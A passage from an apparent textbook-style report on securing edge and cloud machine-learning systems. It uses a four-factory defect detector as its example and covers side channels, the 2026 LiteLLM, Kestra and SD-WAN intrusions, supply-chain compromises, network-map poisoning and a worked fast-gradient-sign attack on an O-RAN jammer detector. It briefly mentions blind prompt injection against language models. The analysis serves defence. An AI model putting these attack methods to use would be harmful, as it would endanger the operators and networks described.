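Masking counters side channels by splitting each sensitive number into random parts. A chip that counts up to 255 and then restarts from 0 can store 7 as 200 and 63, because their sum, 263, wraps around to 7. Next time it might use 31 and 232. Measuring either part alone reveals nothing about the 7. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking multiplied the product of chip area and computing time by 4.7 to 5.4. If the whole increase were in computing time, the plants' 30-millisecond model would take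 141 to 162 milliseconds, far over the 50-millisecond limit. A larger chip could avoid the delay but would cost more.

Shuffling, which performs the calculations in a random order, adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from the kind of measurements that shuffling is meant to make useless.

Obfuscation changes how the weights look without changing what the model computes. Consider one layer of a network and the step after it:

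*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *z* = *Vh* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let *P* be a matrix that reorders the layer's neurons and *D* one that multiplies each by a positive number. The device can then replace the weights with

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*<sup>T</sup>*D*<sup>−1</sup>

and *z* stays the same. For example, a neuron that outputs 4 and feeds into a weight of 3 contributes 12 to the result. If the device doubles the neuron's incoming weights and constant and halves the outgoing weight, the neuron outputs 8 and still contributes 8 × 1.5 = 12. A device could choose new values every time it starts, which would make it harder for an attacker to average many measurements.

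This does not protect against adversarial examples, because a stolen copy of the disguised model gives the same answers as the original. Multiplying by a positive number also preserves the sign of every weight, so the weights still reveal some information. Rounding can upset the exact balance, and some alternatives to ReLU don't allow the scaling at all. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds anything to masking and shuffling.

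Tamper response erases the keys when sensors detect that someone is interfering with the chip. An attacker could exploit this by setting off the sensors on purpose, which might shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment or stop a production line in the four plants.

### Making a stolen copy worth less

Oesch and colleagues recommend assuming that a determined attacker will extract something from a captured device. A company can then try to limit what the attacker can do with whatever was extracted.

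Giving each plant a somewhat different detector could make an adversarial example built for one fail on the others, but models with different weights often have the same weaknesses. Researchers have trained groups of models to differ in their weaknesses in order to make the group stronger when its members vote together. Nobody knows yet whether this method protects a fleet in which each device runs only one of the models. Oesch and colleagues propose testing this directly by extracting some of the models, building attacks from them and measuring how often these succeed on the remaining devices. The protection probably weakens with each captured device. The company would also have to train, check and update four models instead of one.

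Developers can also lock a model to its hardware with a secret key, without which the model gives wrong answers. For one such scheme, researchers later recovered information about the key from the locked model's structure, weights and answers to queries, without reading the key from the chip. Watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's weights or behaviour, can help prove who owns a stolen copy, but they don't prevent a thief from using it privately.

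The company can check for altered models by sending each server test pictures with known answers. This matters most if a bad model came through the official update channel, because its signature would be valid. But a few tests can miss a rare fault. If the altered detector fails on one picture in 10,000, a hundred random test pictures have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case. A compromised server might also detect the test pictures and return the correct answers.

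After a theft, the company can revoke the server's credentials and stop sending it updates, but it can't get the weights back. Each server should therefore have its own credentials, and none should be able to sign updates for the others.

### Who protects what in the cloud

Cloud customers rely on the provider to guard the data center, and a contract divides the remaining security work. *Security Challenges for Cloud or Fog computing-Based AI Applications* (Pakmehr, Aßmuth and colleagues, 2023) cites Amazon's rule that the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers for security "in" it.

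How responsibility is divided between the provider and the customer depends on what the customer rents. If the company with the four plants rents bare virtual machines to retrain its detector, it has to keep their operating systems up to date itself. If it rents a ready-made training service, the provider handles those updates. In both cases, the company decides who may upload pictures and who may download weights.

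Weaknesses in a lower layer affect everything above it, so a careful customer can still suffer from a provider's mistake. Responsibility for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, depends on where the attack happens. If it enters through an employee's computer and encrypts the company's cloud storage, the provider usually can't help unless it has kept backups. If it hits the provider and encrypts the data of many customers, the provider is responsible. Providers are also responsible to their customers for flaws in third-party software they use, such as Log4Shell, which affected services from Amazon and Apple through a widely used logging program.

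Pakmehr and colleagues describe responsibility as simpler in fog computing, but whoever puts a machine near the data also has to protect that machine against physical access. A company that owns its edge servers has no provider to share this work with.

### Why attackers want AI gateways

An AI gateway is a program that forwards requests from a company's applications to language models, often from several providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, lets developers call many models in one format. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, companies use it to avoid depending on one provider, distribute traffic, and manage keys and costs centrally.

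Each provider gives the company a secret key, and the gateway stores these keys together. It issues "virtual keys" to individual teams, so they never see the originals. This leaves fewer places from which someone could steal a provider's key, but an intruder in the gateway may get all the keys at once. A customer who installs a gateway on a rented machine is normally also responsible for securing it.

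The four plants' defect detector doesn't need a gateway because it is not a language model. The company might still use a gateway for an assistant that writes shift reports, in the same cloud account that stores the detector's training pictures.

### Three intrusions in 2026

Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three kinds of AI service. In the LiteLLM case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers entered through a gateway exposed to the internet, and thinks they likely combined two known flaws. One allowed a logged-in user to run commands on the machine, and the other, in the web framework Starlette, could let an attacker bypass the login.

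The attackers now had the gateway's own access. They collected the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the password for its database, which ran as a separate service on Microsoft's cloud. They used that password to copy model settings and virtual keys from the database. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency with the victim's processor and electricity, and removed scheduled tasks that belonged to rival miners. Finally, they added their own login key to a service account, which would have let them back in if the owner had repaired only the original flaws.

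RAGFlow is a system that finds passages in a company's documents for a language model to use. The attackers altered it to send them every new provider key as someone entered it. A victim who replaced the stolen keys without first removing the alteration would therefore have given the attackers the new ones too. Microsoft couldn't determine which flaw the attackers had used, and it saw no mining.

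Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks, called workflows. Microsoft has high confidence that a flaw in Kestra let the attackers skip the login and create a workflow of their own. Workflows are meant to run commands, so the attackers didn't need a second flaw to control the machine. They read the settings of neighbouring containers, where programs often keep passwords and cloud keys, and installed a cryptocurrency miner. A later workflow collected more data and stored it in Kestra.

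Microsoft reports no attempt to change a model's weights or answers in any of these cases. The attackers mostly wanted what intruders on ordinary servers want, although some of the keys they took gave access to AI models. They could have done more with their access. For example, if the company with the four plants ran its retraining as a Kestra workflow, an intruder could change the labels on the pictures just before training, without needing access to the network controller or a plant.

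Other evidence suggests that attackers look for these services deliberately. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow (a tool for building AI applications) and several other services. Most of the reported activity was familiar, such as cryptocurrency mining. But it also included blind prompt injection, an attack on a model's behaviour in which attackers send instructions in the hope that some language model will follow them. In KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, the security company Darktrace describes a real machine on Amazon's cloud, named "LiteLLM-Proxy", that appeared to be mining cryptocurrency on 12 June 2026. The machine also had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using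 AI models.

### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used. In May 2026, it added a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway checks keys, which let attackers read and possibly change the gateway's database. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks began days after the flaw became public. NIST also records the flaw as an entry in CISA's catalogue.

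The LiteLLM flaw that allowed users to run commands followed on 8 June, with a 22 June deadline for action, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*. Microsoft published its account more than two months after that deadline. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added seven more flaws in early September, including some in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette.

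Attackers also exploited at least five flaws in Langflow in 2026. The Stack counted three and reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix one of them. In July, CISA added another to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by the start of September attackers were using yet another, which let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server without logging in.

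A catalogue entry is good evidence that someone has used a flaw in a real attack, but it does not show how many victims there were. Entries can also come late. The Stack found that the flaw with the slow fix was still missing from the catalogue a week after the first reports of attacks, so a company that waits for an entry before updating may be attacked first.

### Attacks through the software supply

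In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Keeping a gateway off the internet would not have stopped these attacks, because the malicious code was in LiteLLM itself. Assured (2026) reports that the attackers began testing some of the stolen credentials within as little as 24 hours.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces an October attack on LiteLLM to a configuration file that the company had published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key, and an attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories. A malicious version of LiteLLM then stayed on the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in that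 time, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this isn't the number of victims.

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malicious code used a startup hook, which runs when Python starts, so a program could set it off without using LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

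Microsoft's advice for gateways is mostly ordinary security practice. Microsoft recommends keeping management pages off the internet, storing provider keys in a separate protected store, and allowing outgoing connections only to services the gateway needs. It also suggests giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, which caps the bill if that key is stolen but doesn't help if a thief takes the provider key itself.

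### Does moving detection into the plant make it safer?

Suppose the company with the four plants moves its detector from the cloud to the edge servers. The two setups are comparable only if the belts are slow enough for the cloud to return results in time. Retraining stays in the cloud in both cases.

| | Detector in the cloud | Detector in the plant | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures each plant sends out daily | 4.3 million | 2,000 | Plant |
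| Connection to the cloud fails | Inspection stops | Inspection continues | Plant |
| Intruder takes over one detection server | Up to four plants affected | One plant affected at first | Plant |
| Copies of the model in factories | None | Four | Cloud |
| Someone opens a cabinet | Can disturb cameras and network equipment | Can also copy or alter the detector | Cloud |
| Keeping servers up to date | Provider may do part of it | Company does all of it, at four sites | Cloud |
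| False labels enter training | All plants affected | All plants affected | Neither |
| Someone deceives a camera | One camera affected | One camera affected | Neither |

Privacy improves greatly because an eavesdropper on the line or an intruder in the cloud sees only the small sample. Flooding the cloud service with traffic no longer stops production, although it may delay the next version of the model.

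The benefit of separating the servers is less certain, because all four run the same software and so share its flaws. Separation helps most against an attacker who has to be in the building.

Putting a copy of the model in each of four cabinets makes theft more likely. If each cabinet has a 1 per cent chance per year that someone copies its model, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 3.9 per cent. The cloud service still has its own copy for retraining, so the risk of theft from the cloud remains.

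For this company, the move is probably worth it. A stopped line costs money every hour, and competitors may well want its pictures. Few people have a use for its defect detector, except perhaps a supplier who wants to get bad parts through inspection. The move could easily not be worth it for a model that detects weapons in airport luggage. Smugglers would have a strong reason to steal it, and a trick that worked on one scanner would work at every airport with the same model.

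To avoid some of the losses, the company can lock the cabinets, check signatures, and give each server a cloud password that works only for uploading its own pictures and downloading new weights. Someone who steals a server from one plant then can't use its password to read the other plants' pictures.

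## Attacks on the software that controls the network

Even if the company with the four plants locks every cabinet, it still depends on a controller for the routes between its machines. An attacker can reach the controller from several directions. An attacker in the data plane, below the controller, can send it false evidence about the network's layout or flood it with packets. A malicious application can attack from the application plane, above it. A false peer can join the control plane itself by posing as another program that runs the network.

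### A false map of the network

The controller usually builds its own map of the network. To find the links between switches, it has each switch send a probe packet out of every port. A neighbouring switch that receives the probe forwards it to the controller, which records a link between the two ports. To find computers, the controller records the port where packets from each address last arrived.

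An ordinary computer can forge the evidence that the controller uses to map links between switches and to locate machines. An intruder with a machine on each of two switches can relay a probe between the machines, so the controller records a direct link that doesn't exist. If this link seems to offer the shortest route, the controller sends traffic over it and through the intruder's machines. With only one machine, the intruder can send packets that carry a server's address, so the controller's map shows the server at the intruder's port. Researchers call these attacks topology poisoning. They corrupt the controller's map rather than a model's training data, although an intruder who diverts training images this way could then corrupt those too.

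*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated both forgeries and found that all the major controllers it examined were vulnerable, including Floodlight, OpenDaylight, Beacon and POX. The paper's defence, TopoGuard, raises an alarm if a probe arrives through a port that has so far behaved as if it were connected to a computer. *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could get around TopoGuard by briefly disconnecting the port, which erased the record of its earlier behaviour. The paper then added a check on how long each probe takes, since a probe relayed by an intruder usually arrives later than one that crosses a real cable.

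### More requests than the controller can handle

Switches send the controller any packet that matches none of their rules, so an attacker can flood the controller just by sending packets that each appear to start a new connection.

A flood of new flows can overload a controller while using little bandwidth. The early controller Ethane could process roughly 10,000 new flows a second. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 672 bits on the line, including the gap before the next one, so that many flows need only about 7 megabits a second, less than 1 per cent of a gigabit line. Modern controllers are much faster, but the switch may become overloaded first, because the processor that sends its requests to the controller is far slower than the hardware that forwards ordinary traffic. Sahbi, Jaidi and Bouhoula (2025), in *Next-Generation Network Security*, list delays, instability and total network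 failure as possible results.

Shin, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2013) proposed a defence against flooding attacks in *AVANT-GUARD*. Most internet connections open with a short exchange of messages, which an attacker using false return addresses can't complete. Their modified switch handles this exchange itself and involves the controller only after the sender completes it. In their tests, ordinary users could still connect during a flood that made an unmodified switch almost useless. The method works only for TCP, the protocol that uses this exchange, so an attacker could send other kinds of packets instead.

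A flood would do little immediate harm inside one of the four plants, because the cameras keep their connections open for long periods and the switches already have rules for them. But if a plant's edge server fails during the flood and the orchestrator moves the detector to another plant, the switches will need new rules to send the pictures there, and the controller won't be able to supply them. The company could avoid this by installing the rules for its backup routes in advance.

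### A malicious application above the controller

An operator may install network applications that other companies wrote. Sahbi and colleagues note that the northbound interface, which these applications use, often has weak access control. An obvious precaution is to give each application only the permissions it needs.

Ujcich, Jero and colleagues (2018) showed in *Cross-App Poisoning in Software-Defined Networking* that limiting each application's permissions is not enough. Applications share information through the controller, so one with few permissions can change data that a more privileged one relies on. Suppose an inventory application may record where computers are but may not write forwarding rules. A malicious developer could make it record a false location for the company's cloud connection. The routing application, which may write rules, would then send the pictures to that location,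 without either application exceeding its permissions.

The researchers built ProvSDN, a defence for the open-source controller ONOS. ProvSDN records which application each piece of data came from and blocks an action if data from a less trusted application influenced it. They report that this adds little delay. An operator still has to decide which applications may influence which others, and a strict policy could block useful combinations of applications.

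### A false peer beside the controller

Production networks use several controllers or management programs, which establish a trusted relationship called peering before they exchange maps, routes and settings. Sng, Boonyakarn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Day Exploitation of Vulnerability (CVE-2026-20245) in Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager*, explain that the components of an SD-WAN check each other's cryptographic certificates, exchange routing tables and then build secure tunnels.

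An intruder can pass this check with a stolen certificate or by exploiting a mistake in the program that checks certificates. The other components then accept the intruder's messages as legitimate, so the intruder doesn't need to forge a link or mislead an application. Encrypting the messages doesn't help, because the intruder is at one end of the encrypted connection.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) built a tool, *Ambusher*, to test the protocols between controllers that work as a group. It sends many unusual sequences of messages and checks for harmful reactions, and it found six potential vulnerabilities in a widely used controller platform. Researchers have studied these protocols much less than those between controllers and switches, but in 2026 the clearest evidence from real networks was of the false-peer attack.

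### Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN

Cisco's SD-WAN product has a Controller, which distributes routes to the equipment at each site, and a Manager, which administrators use to configure the whole network. In February 2026, Cisco released a fix for a flaw in both, publicly listed as CVE-2026-20127, that let an attacker without an account gain administrative access to the network. The flaw has the maximum CVSS severity score of 10.

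Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found evidence of intruders using the flaw going back to at least 2023. It attributes the intrusions to a group that it calls UAT-8616 and considers highly sophisticated. Investigators recognized the flaw only in late 2025, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (2026). The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before its maker had a fix.

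The intruders used it to add a false peer. ACSC describes the peer as a temporary new component that could take trusted actions in the management or control plane. The intruders eventually gained root access, which is complete control of a machine's operating system, and used it to keep long-term access to the networks, according to NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), a joint advisory with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

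Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to find affected systems, collect forensic evidence, install the updates and investigate possible intrusions. On 11 March, CISA (2026) added further required actions and another reporting requirement. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert, *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN* (2026), lists versions that Cisco hosts and manages among the affected products, so customers who rented the service could not assume they were safe.

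Sng and colleagues, from Google's security company Mandiant, give the most detailed public account of a single victim, a service provider. Unauthorized peers connected to its SD-WAN Manager between late 2025 and January 2026, and again in March. That month, an intruder changed the administrator's password, copied the network's configuration and then restored the old password, probably so the real administrator wouldn't notice. In April, the intruder used another zero-day, CVE-2026-20245, to gain root access, then deleted files and ran a script to check that the traces were gone.

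Updating the software did not prevent the connections in March, which involved a device that no longer had the flaw from February. Cisco found that these connections did not rely on a similar flaw, CVE-2026-20182, either, and suggested that the intruder might have stolen certificates in an earlier intrusion. Sng and colleagues could not determine whether the same people were responsible both times.

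From March, less careful attackers widely exploited three other flaws in the Manager that Cisco had fixed in February, mostly with attack code that a security group had published. Cisco Talos grouped this activity into ten clusters. Some attackers mined cryptocurrency, others installed tools for remote control, and one tried to steal passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. These attacks required little skill and worked because the victims hadn't installed Cisco's updates.

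The next major flaw, CVE-2026-76504, let an attacker without an account use the Manager's programming interface as an administrator. Cisco gave it a severity score of 9.8 when it published the fix on 30 September, and offered no workaround for customers who couldn't update. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager Auth Bypass to KEV* (2026) reports that Cisco had learned of attacks that month but did not disclose who was behind them or how many organizations they affected. CISA gave federal agencies until 3 October to install the fix.

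By 1 October, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws listed eight of the product's flaws from 2026, according to Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr. In June, SecurityWeek's *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploited Months Before Patching* had already counted seven known to be exploited. These figures show that attackers kept returning to one product, although a widely used product that many people investigate will also have more flaws on record.

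### VeloCloud Orchestrator

VeloCloud Orchestrator, which Arista now owns, is another program for managing SD-WANs. Like Cisco's Manager, it configures the network equipment at many sites. Despite its name, it doesn't decide where a company's other programs run, as the orchestrator for the four plants does. In 2026, attackers exploited three zero-days in it within four months:

| Month | Flaw | Access it could give | Response |
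|---|---|---|---|
| July | CVE-2026-16812 | The orchestrator's machine and its data, possibly the site equipment too | Fix from Arista; US federal deadline of 30 July |
| September | CVE-2026-93952 | Privileged internal functions, with a route to the site equipment | Fixes for only some versions at first |
| October | CVE-2026-114625 | An operator's privileges | Fix from Arista; US federal deadline of 26 October |

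Arista (2026) gave the July flaw a score of 10 and warned that no setting could prevent the exposure. An attacker needed access to the orchestrator's web interface but no account, so restricting the interface to trusted networks reduced the risk. NIST records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 27 July, the day Arista published its warning, and gave federal agencies three days to act.

In September, some affected versions had no update available. Arista's *Security Advisory 0183* (2026) again concerned versions that customers run themselves. *On-prem VeloCloud Orchestrator under attack, only some versions patched* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Arista had already fixed the versions it hosts, and that the attack worked only with certain settings for how site equipment identifies itself to the orchestrator.

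*Attackers Exploit Third Arista VCO Zero-Day in Four Months* (Arghire, 2026) describes the October flaw as a way to reach internal functions through the orchestrator's database. *Arista VeloCloud Orchestrator Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (Jungco, 2026) gives the federal deadline, which falls only three days after Arghire's article.

### Are these intrusions evidence about SDN?

An SD-WAN shares the basic idea of SDN, which is to put control in a central program. Sng and colleagues connect the two directly, and expect the programs that manage software-defined networks to become primary targets as more organizations adopt such networks. Intruders have used false peers to exploit the trust between control programs, and a group of controllers in a strict software-defined network depends on the same kind of trust.

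There are also good reasons not to treat these flaws as evidence about SDN in particular. They were mostly mistakes in how web interfaces and command-line tools handled logins and input, and similar mistakes occur in ordinary business software. A server that manages traditional routers could have had the same flaws. None of the reports describes a forged link, a flood of requests about unknown flows or a malicious network application. Unlike a strict SDN controller, an SD-WAN controller does not write rules into every switch.

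An SD-WAN links distant sites, often over the internet, so attackers may be able to reach its management programs from outside. A strict SDN controller can instead run on a separate internal network, which an attacker would first have to get into.

The intrusions are therefore strong evidence that a central control program is a valuable target because it has authority over many devices, which is one premise of the argument about attack surfaces. They provide almost no evidence about how often anyone poisons a network map or floods an OpenFlow controller. The lack of reported cases is also weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Habib and colleagues note that many serious SDN attacks never receive a CVE number, partly because of obstacles to disclosure, so a catalogue that starts from CVE numbers would miss them.

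### Whether the intruders wanted machine-learning systems

None of the reports on the Cisco and VeloCloud intrusions discussed here names a machine-learning system as a target. Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks* describes the targeting as apparently indiscriminate. Cisco Talos sees UAT-8616's activity as part of a trend in which attackers seek lasting access to valuable organizations, including critical infrastructure. Both descriptions suggest that the intruders were interested in the networks and whatever was connected to them.

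Cisco Talos thinks one group of attackers probably used AI to help write its remote-control program, partly because of where the group had stored the program.

The reports also contain little about what intruders did with traffic. The Singapore agency says the February flaw gives attackers access that lets them change the network's configuration, control its traffic and move to other systems. Cisco Talos saw UAT-8616 try to change configurations. *Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Cisco saw limited cases of configuration changes reaching edge devices, the network equipment at the customer's sites. Neither account connects these changes to a machine learning model.

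An intruder could have affected a model without any report mentioning it, because investigators of a network intrusion look at logs, accounts and configurations, and may not check whether a detector connected to the network received the right pictures. The harm to the four plants described below is inferred from what a controller can do, and nobody has reported it from a real factory.

### What a captured controller can do to the four plants

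The effect of an attack depends on which controller the intruder captures. Capturing an SD-WAN controller affects traffic between the plants and the cloud service. If a plant also uses strict SDN inside the building, capturing the controller there affects traffic between the cameras, edge server and sorting machinery.

| Power | SD-WAN controller | Controller inside a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Sends training pictures or new weights through the intruder's machine | Connects the edge server to a false source of pictures |
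| Copy | Reveals sampled pictures and new weights | Reveals every picture and result |
| Drop | Stops retraining or updates | Leaves parts uninspected or stops the belt |
| Delay | Makes updates late and can disable a backup server | Makes correct results arrive too late |
| Remove isolation | Lets a computer in one plant reach servers in another | Lets office computers reach cameras and the edge server |

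Encryption limits some of these powers. If the edge server and the cloud service encrypt their connection and check each other's certificates, an intruder who redirects or copies the traffic gets only unreadable data. The SD-WAN tunnel's own encryption is not enough, because the tunnel ends at site equipment that the controller configures. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder from dropping or delaying traffic.

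An intruder who redirects network traffic can get around a signature on a model's weights by supplying an old version that the company signed. Suppose a detector missed a certain kind of crack until the company corrected it in June. In July, an intruder redirects a plant's request for updates to another machine, which returns the version from May. The signature is valid because the company signed that version, so the plant installs it and starts to miss the cracks again. The plant's server can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one it has, or by checking the certificate of the machine that supplies the update.

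Copying is the hardest of these to notice. Each plant uploads sampled pictures at an average of only 0.37 megabits a second. If the connection is unencrypted, an intruder can copy them all without visibly slowing a gigabit line, and would have about 5.8 terabytes of pictures from the four plants after a year. Copying a single update would also give the intruder the detector's weights, which could be used to prepare adversarial examples without entering a building to steal a server. Copying the cameras' full output is much harder to hide, because it amounts to 800 megabits a second per plant.

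If the SD-WAN controller drops the traffic to the cloud, inspection continues with the old detector. Dropping only some of the training updates can do damage that is harder to notice. Inside a plant, the effect of dropped traffic depends on what the machinery does when it receives no result. Ten cameras photograph 180,000 parts an hour. If one part in a thousand is faulty and the machinery lets parts through by default, about 180 faulty parts leave the plant during an hour without pictures. If the belt stops by default, the company loses an hour's production. An intruder who can read the results could also drop only the messages that contain "defective", so that every faulty part would pass while the cameras and the detector worked normally.

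A very short delay can have the same effect. Inspection inside a plant normally takes about 31 of the 50 milliseconds available. A delay of 20 milliseconds brings the total to about 51, so every result arrives too late to remove the faulty part. The detector's accuracy on stored pictures remains perfect, and a person watching the camera feed wouldn't notice the delay. The company would have to measure the time from photograph to removal to find the cause.

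The SD-WAN controller can't delay this local traffic. But if one plant's server fails and another plant takes over, the pictures and results must travel between the plants. Over 300 kilometres, light in the cable takes three milliseconds for the round trip, which leaves 17 of the 50 milliseconds for everything else. An intruder could wait for such a failure and then add enough delay to exceed the 50 milliseconds, so that the backup server runs but its results arrive too late.

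An intruder who has captured the controller can remove the rules that isolate machines from one another, then try to attack the machines themselves. Plants often separate office computers from production equipment so that someone who opens a malicious e-mail attachment doesn't expose the cameras. Without that separation, the intruder can try to enter the edge server from any infected office computer, but still needs a password or a flaw to get in.

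This damage can also last longer. Traffic stops taking a false route once the company regains the controller and corrects its rules, but a changed weight on the edge server remains until somebody finds it. Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ made a similar point to Sharma about VeloCloud, where an intruder in the orchestrator can reach the site equipment. Repairing the orchestrator doesn't undo what the intruder has already done to that equipment, so Costis advises customers to change credentials and check the state of devices at every site. The four plants would have to check the detector's weights and the cameras' software as well as the network equipment.

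## Falsified measurements and machine-learning models that run a network

An intruder who takes over a controller can send false commands to the whole network. If a machine-learning model chooses the commands, an attacker may be able to cause similar harm by falsifying the measurements that the model receives. The controller's software stays intact, and its logs show a normal decision based on the data it had. Much of the research on this problem concerns mobile networks, where models can adjust base stations in less than a second.

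### Open radio access networks

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones and other devices to the operator's core network. All the parts of a base station used to come from one manufacturer. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), an operator can combine parts from several manufacturers because an industry group, the O-RAN Alliance, standardizes the interfaces between them.

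The architecture also adds controllers that can run other companies' software. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of application by where they run and how fast they act:

| Application | Where it runs | Time for one decision | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time controller | Over 1 second | Long-term policy, training of models |
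| xApp | Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Moving phones between cells, sharing out radio capacity |
| dApp (still a research proposal) | The base station's own computers | Under 10 milliseconds | Fast local adjustments |

The near-real-time controller manages base stations roughly as an SDN controller manages switches. Base stations send it measurements such as signal quality and throughput, which a program stores in a database. An xApp reads the latest entries and decides what to do, often using a machine-learning model, and the controller sends the resulting command to the base station. This loop runs too fast for a person to approve each command.

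All the xApps share the database and can read, add and change entries through an interface called the shared data layer. In *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group, which noted that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorization. An xApp could therefore change entries without proving its identity or having permission. Dayaratne and colleagues consider a malicious xApp a more plausible threat than a fake base station or a jammer because it costs an attacker so little. They point out that malicious programs also get into phone app stores, despite the stores' security measures.

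### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose one of the four plants connects a few cameras through its own small 5G network. An xApp looks for jammers, which are transmitters that drown out the cameras' signals. Its detector reads four measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates a score

*s* = 1.8 + Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

and from it the probability of a jammer, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). A jammer is active, and the stored measurements give *s* = 1.0 and *p* = 73 per cent, so the detector gets it right.

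The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, changes the measurements *x* to

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

The gradient ∇*L* lists how quickly the model's error *L*, called the loss, rises as each measurement rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and *ε* sets the size of the change. Here the correct answer is "jammer", the loss is −ln *p*, and the gradient is −(1 − *p*)*w*, or about (1.08, 0.81, −1.35, 1.08). With *ε* = 0.1, the attacker makes these changes:

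| Measurement | Weight | Stored value | Change | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | −4 | 0.30 | +0.1 | 0.40 |
| Throughput | −3 | 0.40 | +0.1 | 0.50 |
| Share of data blocks with errors | 5 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.50 |
| How densely the sender packs data | −4 | 0.35 | +0.1 | 0.45 |

The score falls by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 5 + 4) = 1.6, to −0.6, and the estimated probability of a jammer falls to 35 per cent, so the detector now reports a clean connection. None of the altered values looks unusual, because together they describe a slightly better connection. The thief who used a stolen detector to make a cracked part look sound did the same calculation with a million pixels.

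A related method, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps every value within *ε* of the original. The extra steps don't help against a weighted sum like this one, because its gradient always points the same way, but the method usually finds more effective changes against a neural network.

### A malicious xApp in a laboratory network

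*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests both methods on a small working network in which a base station, a user's device and a jammer exchange real radio signals. Earlier work mostly listed threats or used simulations.

An xApp on the controller looked for interference. If it found none, the base station had the device pack its data as densely as possible. Otherwise, the base station switched to an adaptive setting that packs data less densely when reception is poor. If the xApp missed a jammer, the device would therefore keep sending densely packed data, which interference easily corrupts.

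Chiejina and colleagues built two versions of the detector. One was a neural network with 163,922 weights that took spectrograms as input. Each spectrogram is a picture of a signal's strength at each frequency over 10 milliseconds. The other version had only 6,546 weights and took the same four performance metrics as in the invented example, from 15 successive reports, for 60 numbers in all.

The malicious xApp ran on the same controller and could change the shared database. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and used the xApp to try to make jammed signals look clean. An attacker who wants a particular answer calculates the loss for that answer, then reduces it by subtracting *ε* · sign(∇*L*) from the measurements. The paper prints a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since adding would increase the loss.

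| | Spectrograms | Performance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy under attack, *ε* = 0.1 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy under attack after distillation | 96% | 98.3% |
| Time for one control loop | 545.7 ms | 55.8 ms |

An accuracy of 0 per cent is worse than guessing. Even a detector that always reported a clean signal would be right about the clean ones, so the figure must come from a test on jammed signals alone, or from an attack that made the detector swap the two labels.

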